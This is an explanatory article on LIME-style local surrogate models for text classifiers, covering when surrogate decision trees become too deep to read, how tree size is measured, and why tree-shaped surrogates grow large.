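# When a Local Surrogate Decision Tree Is Too Deep to Explain a Text Classifier

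## What is a local surrogate supposed to do?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, usually with a probability. The labels might be spam or not spam, praise or complaint, or medicine or computer graphics. Such programs are black boxes to most people who depend on them. Anyone can enter a text and see the output, but either the owner keeps the workings private or they consist of thousands or millions of numbers that no reader can make sense of.

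A classifier can score well on test data for the wrong reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. In their explanation of one prediction, the most heavily weighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belong to the atheism class. A classifier trained on the same newsgroup data scored only 57.3% on separately collected web pages about the two subjects.

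An explanation of this kind is post-hoc, meaning that it comes after training and doesn't change the classifier. A common method is to fit a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to the black box's outputs and show people that model instead. A global surrogate has to imitate the black box over its whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate has to imitate it only on inputs close to one instance, such as an email whose sender wants to know why it went to the spam folder.

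### From whole networks to single texts

Decision trees have served as surrogates since the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik presented the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN builds a global surrogate by querying a trained neural network and growing a tree from its answers. At each step, it expands the part of the tree where the most disagreement with the network remains.

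Craven and Shavlik scored their trees on fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same classification. Accuracy instead compares the tree with the true labels. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the time and was right 81.8% of the time. A faithful surrogate is therefore evidence about the classifier, and only indirectly about the world. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports surrogates that closely matched a regression network but predicted the underlying data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

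Across four datasets, TREPAN's fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% with trees of at most 15 internal nodes (the size of a full tree four tests deep). Craven and Shavlik, who chose that cap, included a size limit in the algorithm because they wanted trees that people could understand, and in some domains only a very large tree describes a network with high fidelity.

Using a local surrogate is one way to ease that conflict. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding surrogate explanations* with a toy classifier over two features. A global tree of depth 5 with seven leaves agrees with the classifier on 92% of points. They argue that over a smaller region, a tree of the same size should do at least as well, or a smaller tree should do equally well. They also let trees grow freely inside circles of decreasing radius around one point, and the trees got simpler as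 the circles shrank. These examples are two-dimensional, so they show the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size for a text with sixty different words.

If the region is small enough, almost any simple model will fit, but it will describe almost nothing. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore add coverage, the size of the region that the surrogate is meant to describe, to the two older considerations of fidelity and complexity. Complexity is the size of the surrogate by some stated measure, such as the number of words in a linear model or the depth of a tree. Ideally a surrogate would have high fidelity, high coverage and low complexity, but improving one usually means giving up some of another.

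### The recipe

The best-known method for building local surrogates is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what its standard implementation does with a text:

1. List the distinct words of the text. Each becomes a feature with the value 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. These are the interpretable features, the only things the surrogate may refer to. The black box may work with something quite different inside.
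2. Make altered versions of the text. For each one, pick a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words, then delete that many words at random, in all their occurrences. The default is 5,000 versions. Together they form the neighbourhood.
3. Run the black box on every version and record the probability it returns for the class in question.
4. Give each version a weight according to how close it is to the original.
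5. Fit a simple model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, with the heavier versions counting for more.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* has a small example, a YouTube comment that reads "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". The black box gives it a 99% probability of being spam. Five of the altered versions look like this, with closeness measured simply as the share of words (counting the smiley as one) that remain:

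| Altered version | Probability of spam | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The probability is 0.99 wherever "channel!" is kept and 0.17 wherever it is removed, so the linear surrogate gives "channel!" a large weight and the other words it lists a weight of zero. The black box in this example is itself a decision tree, so deep that Molnar uses it to stand for any model that people can't read.

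Standard LIME has a more elaborate weighting. If the text has *d* distinct words and a version lacks *s* of them, Mardaoui and Garreau show that its weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where ν is a bandwidth, 0.25 by default. Only the number of deleted words matters, and which words they are makes no difference. A version that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of about 0.98, one that has lost half gets about 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths about 0.02. Since the number of deletions is equally likely to be anything from one word to all of them, the average version has lost slightly more than half of its vocabulary. "Close to the original" is thus a fairly generous description of the neighbourhood, much of which consists of fragments that nobody would write.

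The bandwidth sets how much the fragments count, so it also controls coverage. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their experiments, with the same text and classifier, the word "came" counts against the predicted class at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

### What LIME minimises

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

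$$\min_{g \in G}\;\bigl[\,\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)\,\bigr]$$

The symbols stand for the following.

- *x* is the text that needs explaining.
- *f* is the black box. For a classifier, *f*(*x*) is the probability that *x* belongs to the class in question.
- *G* is the family of models that one is prepared to show people, for instance all linear models or all decision trees, and *g* is one member of it.
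- π<sub>*x*</sub> is the weighting by closeness to *x*.
- 𝓛 is the loss, a measure of how badly *g* imitates *f* in the region that the weights mark out. Low loss means high fidelity.
- Ω(*g*) is the complexity of *g*.

The explanation that comes out is the *g* for which the sum in brackets is smallest. For the loss, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

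where *z* is an altered text and *z'* is the row of ones and zeros that records which words it still contains. For every version one takes the difference between the black box's probability and the surrogate's, squares it, multiplies it by the version's weight, and adds up the results.

The complexity term, Ω, is less settled. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that Ω could be the depth of a decision tree, but they work only with linear models (later methods use trees instead). For text, they set Ω to zero if the model uses at most *K* words and to infinity otherwise, which is a hard cap. They say *K* could be as large as the user can handle, but in their experiments they fixed it at 6 words when people had to compare two classifiers and at 10 when people had to improve one.

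According to Molnar's chapter, LIME in practice optimises only the loss, and the user has to fix the complexity beforehand. The formula includes both fidelity and simplicity, but the algorithm doesn't weigh one against the other. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the same objective with an explicit multiplier λ in front of the simplicity term, which shows that someone has to decide how much fidelity a simpler model is worth. If nobody limits the size of a tree, nothing in the loss stops the fitting procedure from adding tests as long as they improve the match.

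A surrogate restricted to words can also miss part of the black box's behavior, however well it is fitted. The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a Python tool that implements LIME for text, includes an artificial black box whose output depends on whether the text contains the word "medication" and whether its length in characters is odd or even. A surrogate that uses only words and word pairs picks out "medication", misses the effect of length, and agrees with the black box on about 79% of the weighted versions. Agreement rises to 100% once the tutorial adds odd or even length to the features, but a user would have to suspect that length matters before adding it.

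### How to read a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of tests in a fixed order. In the trees discussed here, each test is a yes-or-no question. A reader starts at the top, applies the test there to the input, and follows the branch for the answer to either another test or a leaf, which contains the tree's prediction. The tests along the way form the path for that input. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path.

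For the YouTube comment, a tree of depth 1 would be enough. It tests only whether "channel!" is present. Its two leaves have the values 0.99 and 0.17, which reproduce all five rows of the table above.

Molnar explains in *Decision trees* that the value in a leaf is the average outcome of the training examples that end up there. For a local surrogate, the training examples are altered texts and the outcomes come from the black box. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same value, however much the inputs differ in other respects.

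### Kidney stones

The eli5 tutorial also explains a real classifier, which sorts newsgroup posts into four groups (atheism, computer graphics, medicine and Christianity) and gets about 89% of test posts right. The classifier compresses each post into 100 numbers, then applies a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to those numbers, so one can't simply look up which words matter. In the post to be explained, someone recalls having kidney stones and writes about medication, pain and surgery. The black box puts the post in the medical group, sci.med, with probability 0.995.

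By default the tool fits a linear surrogate to 5,000 altered versions of the post. The tutorial then swaps in a decision tree with a maximum depth of 2. That tree tests whether "kidney" is present and then, on both branches, whether "pain" is. It has four leaves, and for three of them the tutorial also gives the black box's own output on a matching text, namely the post with just those words taken out:

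| "kidney" | "pain" | Share of altered versions | Tree: probability of sci.med | Black box on the matching text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 38.2% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| present | absent | 22.8% | 0.94 | 0.979 |
| absent | present | 10.6% | 0.98 | not given |
| absent | absent | 28.4% | 0.66 | 0.894 |

This explanation is very easy to read. Either word is enough to keep the post firmly in the medical group, and if both are missing, the classifier's confidence falls considerably.

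The last row is far off, though. With only "kidney" and "pain" removed, the black box still returns 0.894, while the tree gives 0.66. Another experiment in the tutorial helps explain the gap. It also deletes "recall", "stones", "medication" and "tech", and the black box's probability for sci.med falls to 0.376, behind Christianity at 0.414. The tree still gives 0.66, because both texts lack "kidney" and "pain" and so reach the same leaf. The leaf's value is an average over more than a quarter of the neighbourhood, including many versions that have also lost most of their other medical words. It summarises that group fairly, but it is a poor estimate for the text missing only "kidney" and "pain", which is the text a reader would naturally take it to describe.

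The tool's quality scores don't reveal the problem. The tutorial reports two scores, both computed on fresh altered versions and weighted by closeness. Accuracy is the share of versions for which the surrogate and the black box give the same most likely group. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the black box's, and it is zero when they match exactly.

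| Surrogate | Weighted accuracy | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (default) | 0.986 | 0.020 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 0.984 | 0.038 |

The tree and the linear model have similar accuracy, but the tree's 0.984 mostly reflects how seldom the deletions change the black box's answer. Sci.med is the most likely group in all four leaves, so the tree assigns every version to sci.med, and a tree with no tests would get the same score. The divergence is more informative here, and by that measure the tree is nearly twice as far from the black box as the linear model is. The tutorial gives a more extreme example, changing no more than three characters per version. Accuracy is then above 0.999 because nearly all the versions are easy, but the divergence is 0.71.

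A small, clear surrogate with a fidelity score of 98% can still be wrong about the case it seems to describe. But anyone can discover the tree's error, because the statement in its last leaf is short enough to check with two deletions and one query, as the tutorial does.

An obvious remedy is to let the tree grow. A further test on "medication", for example, would send the two texts to different leaves, and more tests would split the group more finely, but each test also gives the reader more to get through. *Context-Adaptive Inference* notes that surrogates with high fidelity often become complex and hard to read, and recommends that a complex one come with a readable summary. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), which deals with image classifiers, argues that the surrogate should be as simple as possible, since a complex one would itself need interpreting.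 Poyiadzi and colleagues likewise warn that a reader may learn little or nothing from a deep tree. None of them gives a depth at which this happens, and it presumably depends on whether the reader has to work through the whole model by hand (simulatability) or only needs one statement from it.

Both positions start from the premise that a surrogate only approximates the black box, and that people accept the approximation because they can read the surrogate but not the black box.

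## What is lost when the surrogate tree is too deep?

The main objection to surrogate trees with dozens of levels or hundreds of leaves is that a surrogate that nobody can read has little to recommend it. In steps, the objection goes like this:

1. People use a surrogate in place of a black box because they can understand the surrogate and can't understand the black box.
2. Understanding a surrogate means being able to follow it from an input to its output.
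3. Nobody can follow a tree with dozens of levels or hundreds of leaves.
4. A surrogate matches its black box only approximately.
5. Therefore, anyone who receives such a tree has exchanged an exact model that they can't read for an approximate model that they can't read.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so a defender of large surrogate trees must reject at least one of them. Most of the disagreement is about whether understanding a surrogate means following it, but the other premises have exceptions too.

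### Why people want a surrogate

People who build surrogates generally intend them to be understood. Ribeiro and colleagues require explanations to be interpretable, which they say depends on the user's limitations. They don't think it reasonable to expect any user to comprehend a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if the user can inspect every weight. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, describe the same problem for trees. A tree that imitates a black box with high fidelity may have hundreds of nodes and tens of levels, so although it is interpretable in principle, it is too big for people to take in.

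*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) describes a way to change the black box itself by training neural networks to resemble compact decision trees, which people can step through quickly.

But a surrogate can have uses that don't require anyone to read it. A program can search a tree of any size, for instance to find the smallest change to a text that would alter the tree's prediction. Someone who fits a tree for that purpose still wants to understand what the search finds.

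### Whether a surrogate has to be approximate

Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Even networks trained to resemble trees don't fully match them. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *one way to think about ml transparency*, cite agreement on about 85–90% of test examples and ask how to interpret the network on the rest.

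For a short text, however, a tree can be exact on the whole neighbourhood. A text with ten distinct words has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations of present and absent words, and a tree with one leaf for each combination reproduces the black box's output on all of them. For a text with 60 distinct words, such a tree would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> leaves. Smaller trees can also be exact in some cases. *LIMETREE* (2025) introduces a version of LIME that uses decision trees and gives conditions under which its surrogates have full fidelity.

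This exception doesn't help much if the tree is unreadable. A tree with a leaf for every combination is just a table of the black box's answers, and anyone who can query the black box can get those answers without the tree. Adilova and colleagues also point out that a mimic model reaches the same or similar predictions by a different logic from the original. Even perfect agreement on outputs therefore wouldn't show how the black box arrives at them.

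### What it means to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the standard account of what it takes to follow a model. He complains that machine learning papers often call models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else one can learn from it, whether or not its workings become clear.

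Simulatability is Lipton's term for the transparency of a model as a whole. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. He then gives a more practical test: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks that the limits of human cognition leave an ambiguity of only several orders of magnitude. (That still leaves plenty to argue about, since a tree with 10 leaves and a tree with 1,000 are only two orders of magnitude apart.)

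Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. He suggests that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network. If he is right, a model's interpretability depends on its size, and a surrogate isn't necessarily readable just because it is a decision tree.

Lipton's comparison of trees with neural networks is more convincing for the size of the model than for the computation behind a single prediction. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output contains 13 adjustable numbers. A tree with 500 leaves is much larger, with 499 tests and 500 leaf values. But each test is an easy yes-or-no question, and a single prediction needs only the tests on one path. If the tree is well balanced, that means at most nine questions, which many people would prefer to the network's multiplications.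 Lipton notes that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of a path, and that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one for model size and one for the computation behind a prediction. He argues for the comparison from the definition of simulatability and reports no experiment with readers.

A deep tree also keeps a kind of transparency that Lipton calls decomposability, in which each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. A test such as "does the text contain 'refund'?" is as clear in a tree with four thousand leaves as in one with four. The parts of many black boxes have no such meaning. The objection is therefore slightly overstated in equating a huge tree with a black box, since readers can understand any piece of the tree, though they can't put the pieces together.

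### The premise that defenders reject

Defenders of large trees can accept that surrogates exist to be understood and that nobody can follow a very large one. They argue that the reader only has to understand a statement that a program extracts from the tree, not the tree itself.

*LIMETREE* lists several such statements that a single tree can yield: a picture of its own structure, importance scores for the words, a rule taken from one path, examples that reach the same leaf, answers to what-if questions, and counterfactuals (changed versions of the input that receive a different prediction). Only the picture obviously requires a small tree. "Without the word 'refund', the label would have been praise" is equally easy to read whether it comes from a tree with 5 leaves or 500. *LIMETREE* itself favours shallow trees and penalises size, so although its list can be used in this defence, the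 paper does not argue for enormous trees.

Lipton's account partly supports both sides. He accepts that post-hoc explanations can be useful even when they don't show precisely how a model works, which is all the defenders need in principle. But he wants anyone who claims post-hoc interpretability to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. He also warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. This matters more for a statement from a large tree, because the reader can't compare it with the rest of the tree. The reader can still check a single change against the black box, as with the kidney-stone tree, but checking a statement about many inputs would take many queries.

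### Four things a reader might fail to do

"Following" a tree could mean any of at least four tasks, and a tree can be too large for one but still manageable for another.

One way to use a surrogate tree is to read the whole tree and learn how the black box behaves across the neighbourhood. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) treats every path from the top to a leaf as a rule, with the tests as its conditions and the leaf's value as its conclusion. A tree with 500 leaves is therefore a list of 500 rules, and a reader who wants the overall picture has to take in all of them.

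Reading a single path may be much easier than reading the whole tree. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish the complexity of the whole tree from the local complexity of one prediction, which is the number of conditions on its path and can't exceed the tree's depth. A full tree with 512 leaves has only nine tests on each path, so a path can be readable even when the tree has hundreds of leaves, but great depth can make paths too long to read. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) states that trees learned from modern datasets have paths so long that they obscure the explanation. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) reports that trees with a depth limit of 20 gave explanations well above the 5–9 conditions that it cites as the limit of human understanding. Both works concern trees trained directly on data, but path length matters to a reader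 in the same way when the tree is a surrogate.

In a surrogate tree built on word deletion, each test checks whether a word from the original text is present. The original contains all of its own words, so the answer to every test on its path is "present". A path of 20 tests is therefore a list of 20 words from the text, and readers can't tell from the list which of them the prediction depends on.

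That is a separate task, and a reader can fail at it even with a short path in front of them. Suppose a surrogate sorts messages into complaints, praise and questions, using two words from the message:

| "thanks" | "refund" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | complaint |
| present | absent | praise |
| absent | present | complaint |
| absent | absent | question |

If the tree tests "thanks" first, the path of the original message is "thanks" present, "refund" present, complaint. The word "refund" is enough to make the message a complaint, but someone who sees only this path might reasonably suppose that both words contributed. To learn from the tree that "thanks" makes no difference, they would have to check the branch where "thanks" is absent, which is easy here but impractical by hand in a tree with 500 leaves.

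Such superfluous tests are common. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that a path can contain arbitrarily more features than the prediction requires, even in the smallest tree that represents a given function. It also reports superfluous tests in textbook trees and in trees that other researchers optimised for small size. According to *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), paths with superfluous tests cover as much as 98% of the possible inputs for some trees. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary conditions could keep a doctor from focusing on the symptoms crucial to a diagnosis. They conclude that a program should compute which conditions matter instead of leaving readers to infer it from the path, and this supports the defenders of large trees.

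The remaining task is to predict what happens when the text changes. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, call this "what if" local explainability and distinguish it from running the model on the original input. In their example, a defence lawyer's client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want both to verify the score and to argue about how much small changes to the client's details would alter it.

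A path only partly shows how deleting a word would affect the tree's prediction. Deleting a word that the path doesn't test for leaves the prediction unchanged. If the path does test for the word, deleting it sends the text down another branch, and the path doesn't show where that branch leads. The new route may also be longer. In an example tree from Slack and colleagues, one input reaches its leaf after 5 tests, and a changed version of that input needs 10.

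### Measures that disagree

These tasks differ, so researchers understandably measure the size of a tree in different ways. Depth and the number of leaves describe the whole tree. The length of the explained path describes only the prediction at hand, and the average path length describes a typical input. Another measure is the number of distinct words, either in the tree or on a path. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) credits the path version to Souza and colleagues, who count the distinct attributes along the path. When the tests are for the presence of words, this count equals the path length, because there is no reason to test for the same word twice. It can be smaller when a tree tests numerical features, since a path may test the same feature several times with different thresholds.

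Slack and colleagues propose another measure, the number of operations a computer performs to run the model on an input. They count 17 operations for a path of 5 tests and 32 for a path of 10, or three per test plus two. For a tree, the count depends only on path length. But it can also be applied to linear models and neural networks, so it allows the sort of comparison that Lipton makes.

These measures can rank the same trees in opposite orders. One example uses a chain of ten tests, each for a different word of the explained text. At every test, one answer leads to a leaf and the other to the next test. The chain can stop at the first absent word or at the first present word. The table compares both versions with a full tree of depth 4, in which every path has four tests.

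| Measure | Chain that stops at the first absent word | Chain that stops at the first present word | Full tree of depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Leaves | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| Path of the explained text | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Average path, if each word is present half the time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Average path over LIME's altered versions of a 60-word text | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Distinct words in the tree | 10 | 10 | 4 to 15 |
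| Operations for the explained text | 32 | 5 | 14 |

The full tree is much simpler than either chain when measured by depth, but more complex when measured by number of leaves or average path length. Its 15 tests may use as few as four different words if all the tests at each level check for the same word.

The average of 2.0 comes from adding up the chances of reaching each test. Every input faces the first test, half of them reach the second, a quarter reach the third, and so on:

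$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{512} \approx 2.0$$

This assumes that the words come and go independently. In LIME's altered versions they don't, because the number of deletions varies so much from one version to the next. A version that has lost one word has probably lost many others too. If a text has *d* distinct words, the chance that *k* particular words all survive is

$$\frac{d-k}{d\,(k+1)}$$

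With *d* = 60, summing this for *k* from 0 to 9 gives an average of 2.8 tests for the chain that stops at the first absent word. The other chain's average is 3.0. Both averages are unweighted. LIME gives more weight to versions that keep most of their words, which would raise the 2.8 and lower the 3.0.

The two chains are almost identical by every measure of the whole tree, yet the explained text passes through ten tests in one and a single test in the other. A shorter path does not guarantee that fewer changes to the text would reverse the classification. Suppose the chains describe two spam filters. In the chain that stops at the first absent word, a text is spam only if it contains all ten words. The path is long, but the sender can escape the filter by deleting any one of those words. In the chain that stops at the first present word, any one of the ten words makes a text spam. The path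 has a single test, so the explanation is very short, but the sender has to delete that word and the other nine to escape the filter.

No single measure seems to be the best general substitute for asking readers. Slack and colleagues cite work by Lage and colleagues, who used tests with people to choose among decision trees. The measure that best matched what people found interpretable, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, varied between datasets.

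*LIMETREE* lets the choice of complexity measure depend on the kind of explanation the user wants. Its complexity term is either the depth divided by *d*, the number of interpretable features, or the number of leaves divided by 2<sup>*d*</sup>. It suggests depth when people will look at the tree or at rules taken from it, and leaves or a mixture of the two for unbalanced trees. Dividing by the largest possible value keeps the term between 0 and 1, but it also makes the penalty depend on how many distinct words the text has. A tree of depth 20 gets the maximum penalty of 1 for a text with 20 distinct words and only 0.33 for a text with 60, although a path of 20 tests is no easier to read in the longer text. The problem is worse with leaves, because a tree with 500 leaves gets a penalty of about 4 × 10<sup>−16</sup> for a text with 60 distinct words. This is too small to limit the tree's size,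 which will depend almost entirely on how much fidelity the user demands.

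## Why do surrogate trees for text grow deep?

The size of a surrogate tree depends on the fidelity the user demands, the black box, and the software that builds the tree. The black box may behave in a way that no small tree can describe. The software may also build a larger tree than that behaviour requires, and better software can remove only this excess.

### Many words that each count a little

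A surrogate built on word deletion has one yes-or-no feature per distinct word, so a review with 60 distinct words gives the tree 60 possible tests. Many text classifiers use a large share of those words. Logistic regression, a standard choice, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text. Trees are bad at representing sums because they can test only one word at a time, and each answer leads to a separate branch where the remaining words have to be tested again.

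Suppose a review contains three words of praise, "fresh", "friendly" and "quick", and the black box labels it praise as long as at least two of them remain. A tree can test "fresh" and then "friendly". If both are present or both are absent, the third word can't change the label, so the tree stops there with one leaf for each case. If only one is present, the tree must also test "quick". This can happen in two ways, each ending in two leaves, so the tree has six leaves in total and a depth of 3.

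With 11 such words, of which at least six must remain, a path ends as soon as the tree has found six words present or six words absent. Consider the paths that end with the sixth present word after *j* absent ones, where *j* can be anything from 0 to 5. The last test on such a path found a present word, and the *j* absent words can fall anywhere among the 5 + *j* tests before it. The number of these paths is

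$$\sum_{j=0}^{5}\binom{5+j}{j} = 1 + 6 + 21 + 56 + 126 + 252 = 462$$

The same number of paths end with the sixth absent word, so the tree has 924 leaves. This is C(12, 6), the number of ways to choose 6 things out of 12. A tree for 2*k* + 1 words has C(2*k* + 2, *k* + 1) leaves. For three words, this gives C(4, 2) = 6, as counted above.

The 11-word tree has a depth of 11, and 504 of its leaves lie at that depth. If each word is present half the time, a text goes through 9.3 tests on average. Reordering the tests doesn't make the tree smaller. All the words count equally, so what remains to be tested depends only on how many of the words tested so far are present and how many are absent. Every exact tree that stops as early as possible therefore has 924 leaves.

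A linear surrogate can represent the same rule with 11 equal weights and a cut-off. Each word present adds one point, and the surrogate predicts "praise" when the total is at least six.

| Words that count equally | Weights in a linear surrogate | Leaves in an exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 70 |
| 11 | 11 | 924 |
| 15 | 15 | 12,870 |
| 21 | 21 | 705,432 |

At 15 words, the exact tree already has more leaves than LIME has altered versions to fit it on.

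The problem is specific to single trees. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023) point out in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* that a random forest, which takes a majority vote over many trees, can represent a majority of *n* words with *n* trees of one test each. For 11 words, that is 22 leaves in total. They also cite a proof that a single tree needs on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup>/√*n* nodes, the rate at which the last column of the table grows.

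These counts are for trees that reproduce only the label. LIME's surrogates approximate probabilities, which can be harder. If each of the 11 words raises the probability by the same amount, the tree must test all of them on every path, because any untested word would still affect the value. It therefore needs 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 leaves, although they contain only 12 different values.

Equal word weights are a bad case for trees. If one word outweighs all the others combined, testing for that word alone reproduces the label. Most classifiers that add up word weights presumably fall between these extremes.

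The path for the full review is also shorter than the tree's depth, because all 11 words are present and the tree stops after six tests. But the six words on that path are arbitrary. They depend on the order of the tests, and any of the 462 possible groups of six would do equally well. A reader who sees only the path could easily conclude that the other five words don't matter.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of the difficulty with sums. In the datasets it used, people had picked the better of two chatbot answers. A language model proposed principles that might explain the choices, then used each principle to vote for one answer, the other or neither. The study compared several ways of combining these votes to predict the person's choice. Averaged over 18 combinations of datasets and models, a majority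 vote was right on 60.7% of held-out pairs and a decision tree on 58.0%. With a better set of principles, the figures were 64.6% and 62.3%.

Those gaps are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so how often the methods agree is more informative. With the better principles, the tree agreed with the majority vote on 83.7% of pairs but with a priority rule on 95.5%. A priority rule follows the most accurate principle that applies and ignores the rest. For *d* principles it needs a tree with only 2*d* + 1 leaves, or 23 leaves for 11 principles. Clifford and colleagues suggest that trees of limited size end up close to priority rules because they have too few leaves to count votes. These trees predict people's choices and don't imitate a black box, but a size-limited surrogate would have the same problem with a classifier that adds up evidence from many words.

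### Where a tree is the shorter description

Trees do better when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a review says that the food was "not good", and the black box responds to the two words like this:

| "not" | "good" | Black box: probability of praise | Tree | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| absent | present | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| present | absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
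| absent | absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The tree tests "good" first and, if it is present, "not", so it needs only three leaves to match the black box exactly. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares to the four rows starts at 0.7, subtracts 0.4 for "not" and gives "good" a weight of zero. The weight is zero because "good" raises the probability by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is present, and the two effects cancel. The linear surrogate is off by 0.2 in every row, and its zero weight makes "good" look irrelevant.

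A richer set of features can fix this. According to its source code, eli5's text explainer uses both single words and two-word sequences as features by default. With "not good" as a feature, a linear surrogate can match the table exactly by starting at 0.5, adding 0.4 for "good" and subtracting 0.8 for "not good". But the tool takes these sequences from the original text, so it has no "not good" feature for a sentence like "I would not call this food good".

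Either-or conditions can also favour trees. For example, a spam filter might block a message if it contains both "free" and "prize", or both "bank" and "password". A tree can express this rule with seven leaves and a depth of 4, but no set of linear weights can, even if it only has to get the labels right. The weights of "free" and "prize" would have to add up to at least the cut-off, and so would those of "bank" and "password", so all four would total at least twice the cut-off. But the filter allows a message with only "free" and "bank", or only "prize" and "password", so each of these pairs would have to total less than the cut-off, and all four weights less than twice the cut-off.

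Even here, the tree has to test for "bank" and "password" twice, once for messages without "free" and once for messages with "free" but not "prize". Each additional pair of words roughly doubles the number of leaves, and a tree for five pairs has 63 leaves and a depth of 10. *On Explaining Decision Trees* gives a four-feature example in which two values determine the output but a path tests all four features.

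Some evidence suggests that words in real texts affect each other's meaning in this way. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) names strong interaction between features as a reason why random word deletion works poorly on text. Most direct comparisons of trees and linear models use other kinds of data. For images, *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (2019) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a tree to capture interactions, and reports better fidelity and understandability.

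*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used mortality data in an experiment where only age and body mass index should have mattered. As the true relationship became less linear, a linear model began to rely on irrelevant features. For a text, the explanation would then list words that the black box does not use. But the tree-based model in this comparison was the sum of many trees, which nobody could read the way they would read a single tree.

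*ConceptTree* (2026) compared a single tree with a sparse linear model for controlling a robot, using the same named concepts for both, and found that the tree used fewer concepts per decision. But the comparison favours the tree, because it counts only the concepts on the paths the tree used, while for the linear model it counts every concept with a nonzero weight. By the same method, the 924-leaf tree would look simpler than its linear equivalent, since its average path uses 9.3 words and the linear model uses 11.

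Whether a linear surrogate or a tree gives the shorter description depends on the text classifier. For the kidney-stone post, the linear surrogate was closer to the black box than the depth-2 tree was, as expected if many medical words each contributed a little. Someone who doesn't know how a classifier combines words can fit both surrogates and compare them.

### Growth by default

A tree can also become large because the software's default settings don't limit its size. By default, *DecisionTreeClassifier* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has no maximum depth, can split a node with only two samples, allows leaves with a single sample, and does no pruning (cutting back branches after the tree has grown). According to the documentation, these defaults produce fully grown trees that can be very large on some datasets.

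With these settings, the algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, meaning all its samples have the same label. A surrogate's samples are altered texts, and the algorithm splits them on whatever words happen to separate the labels.

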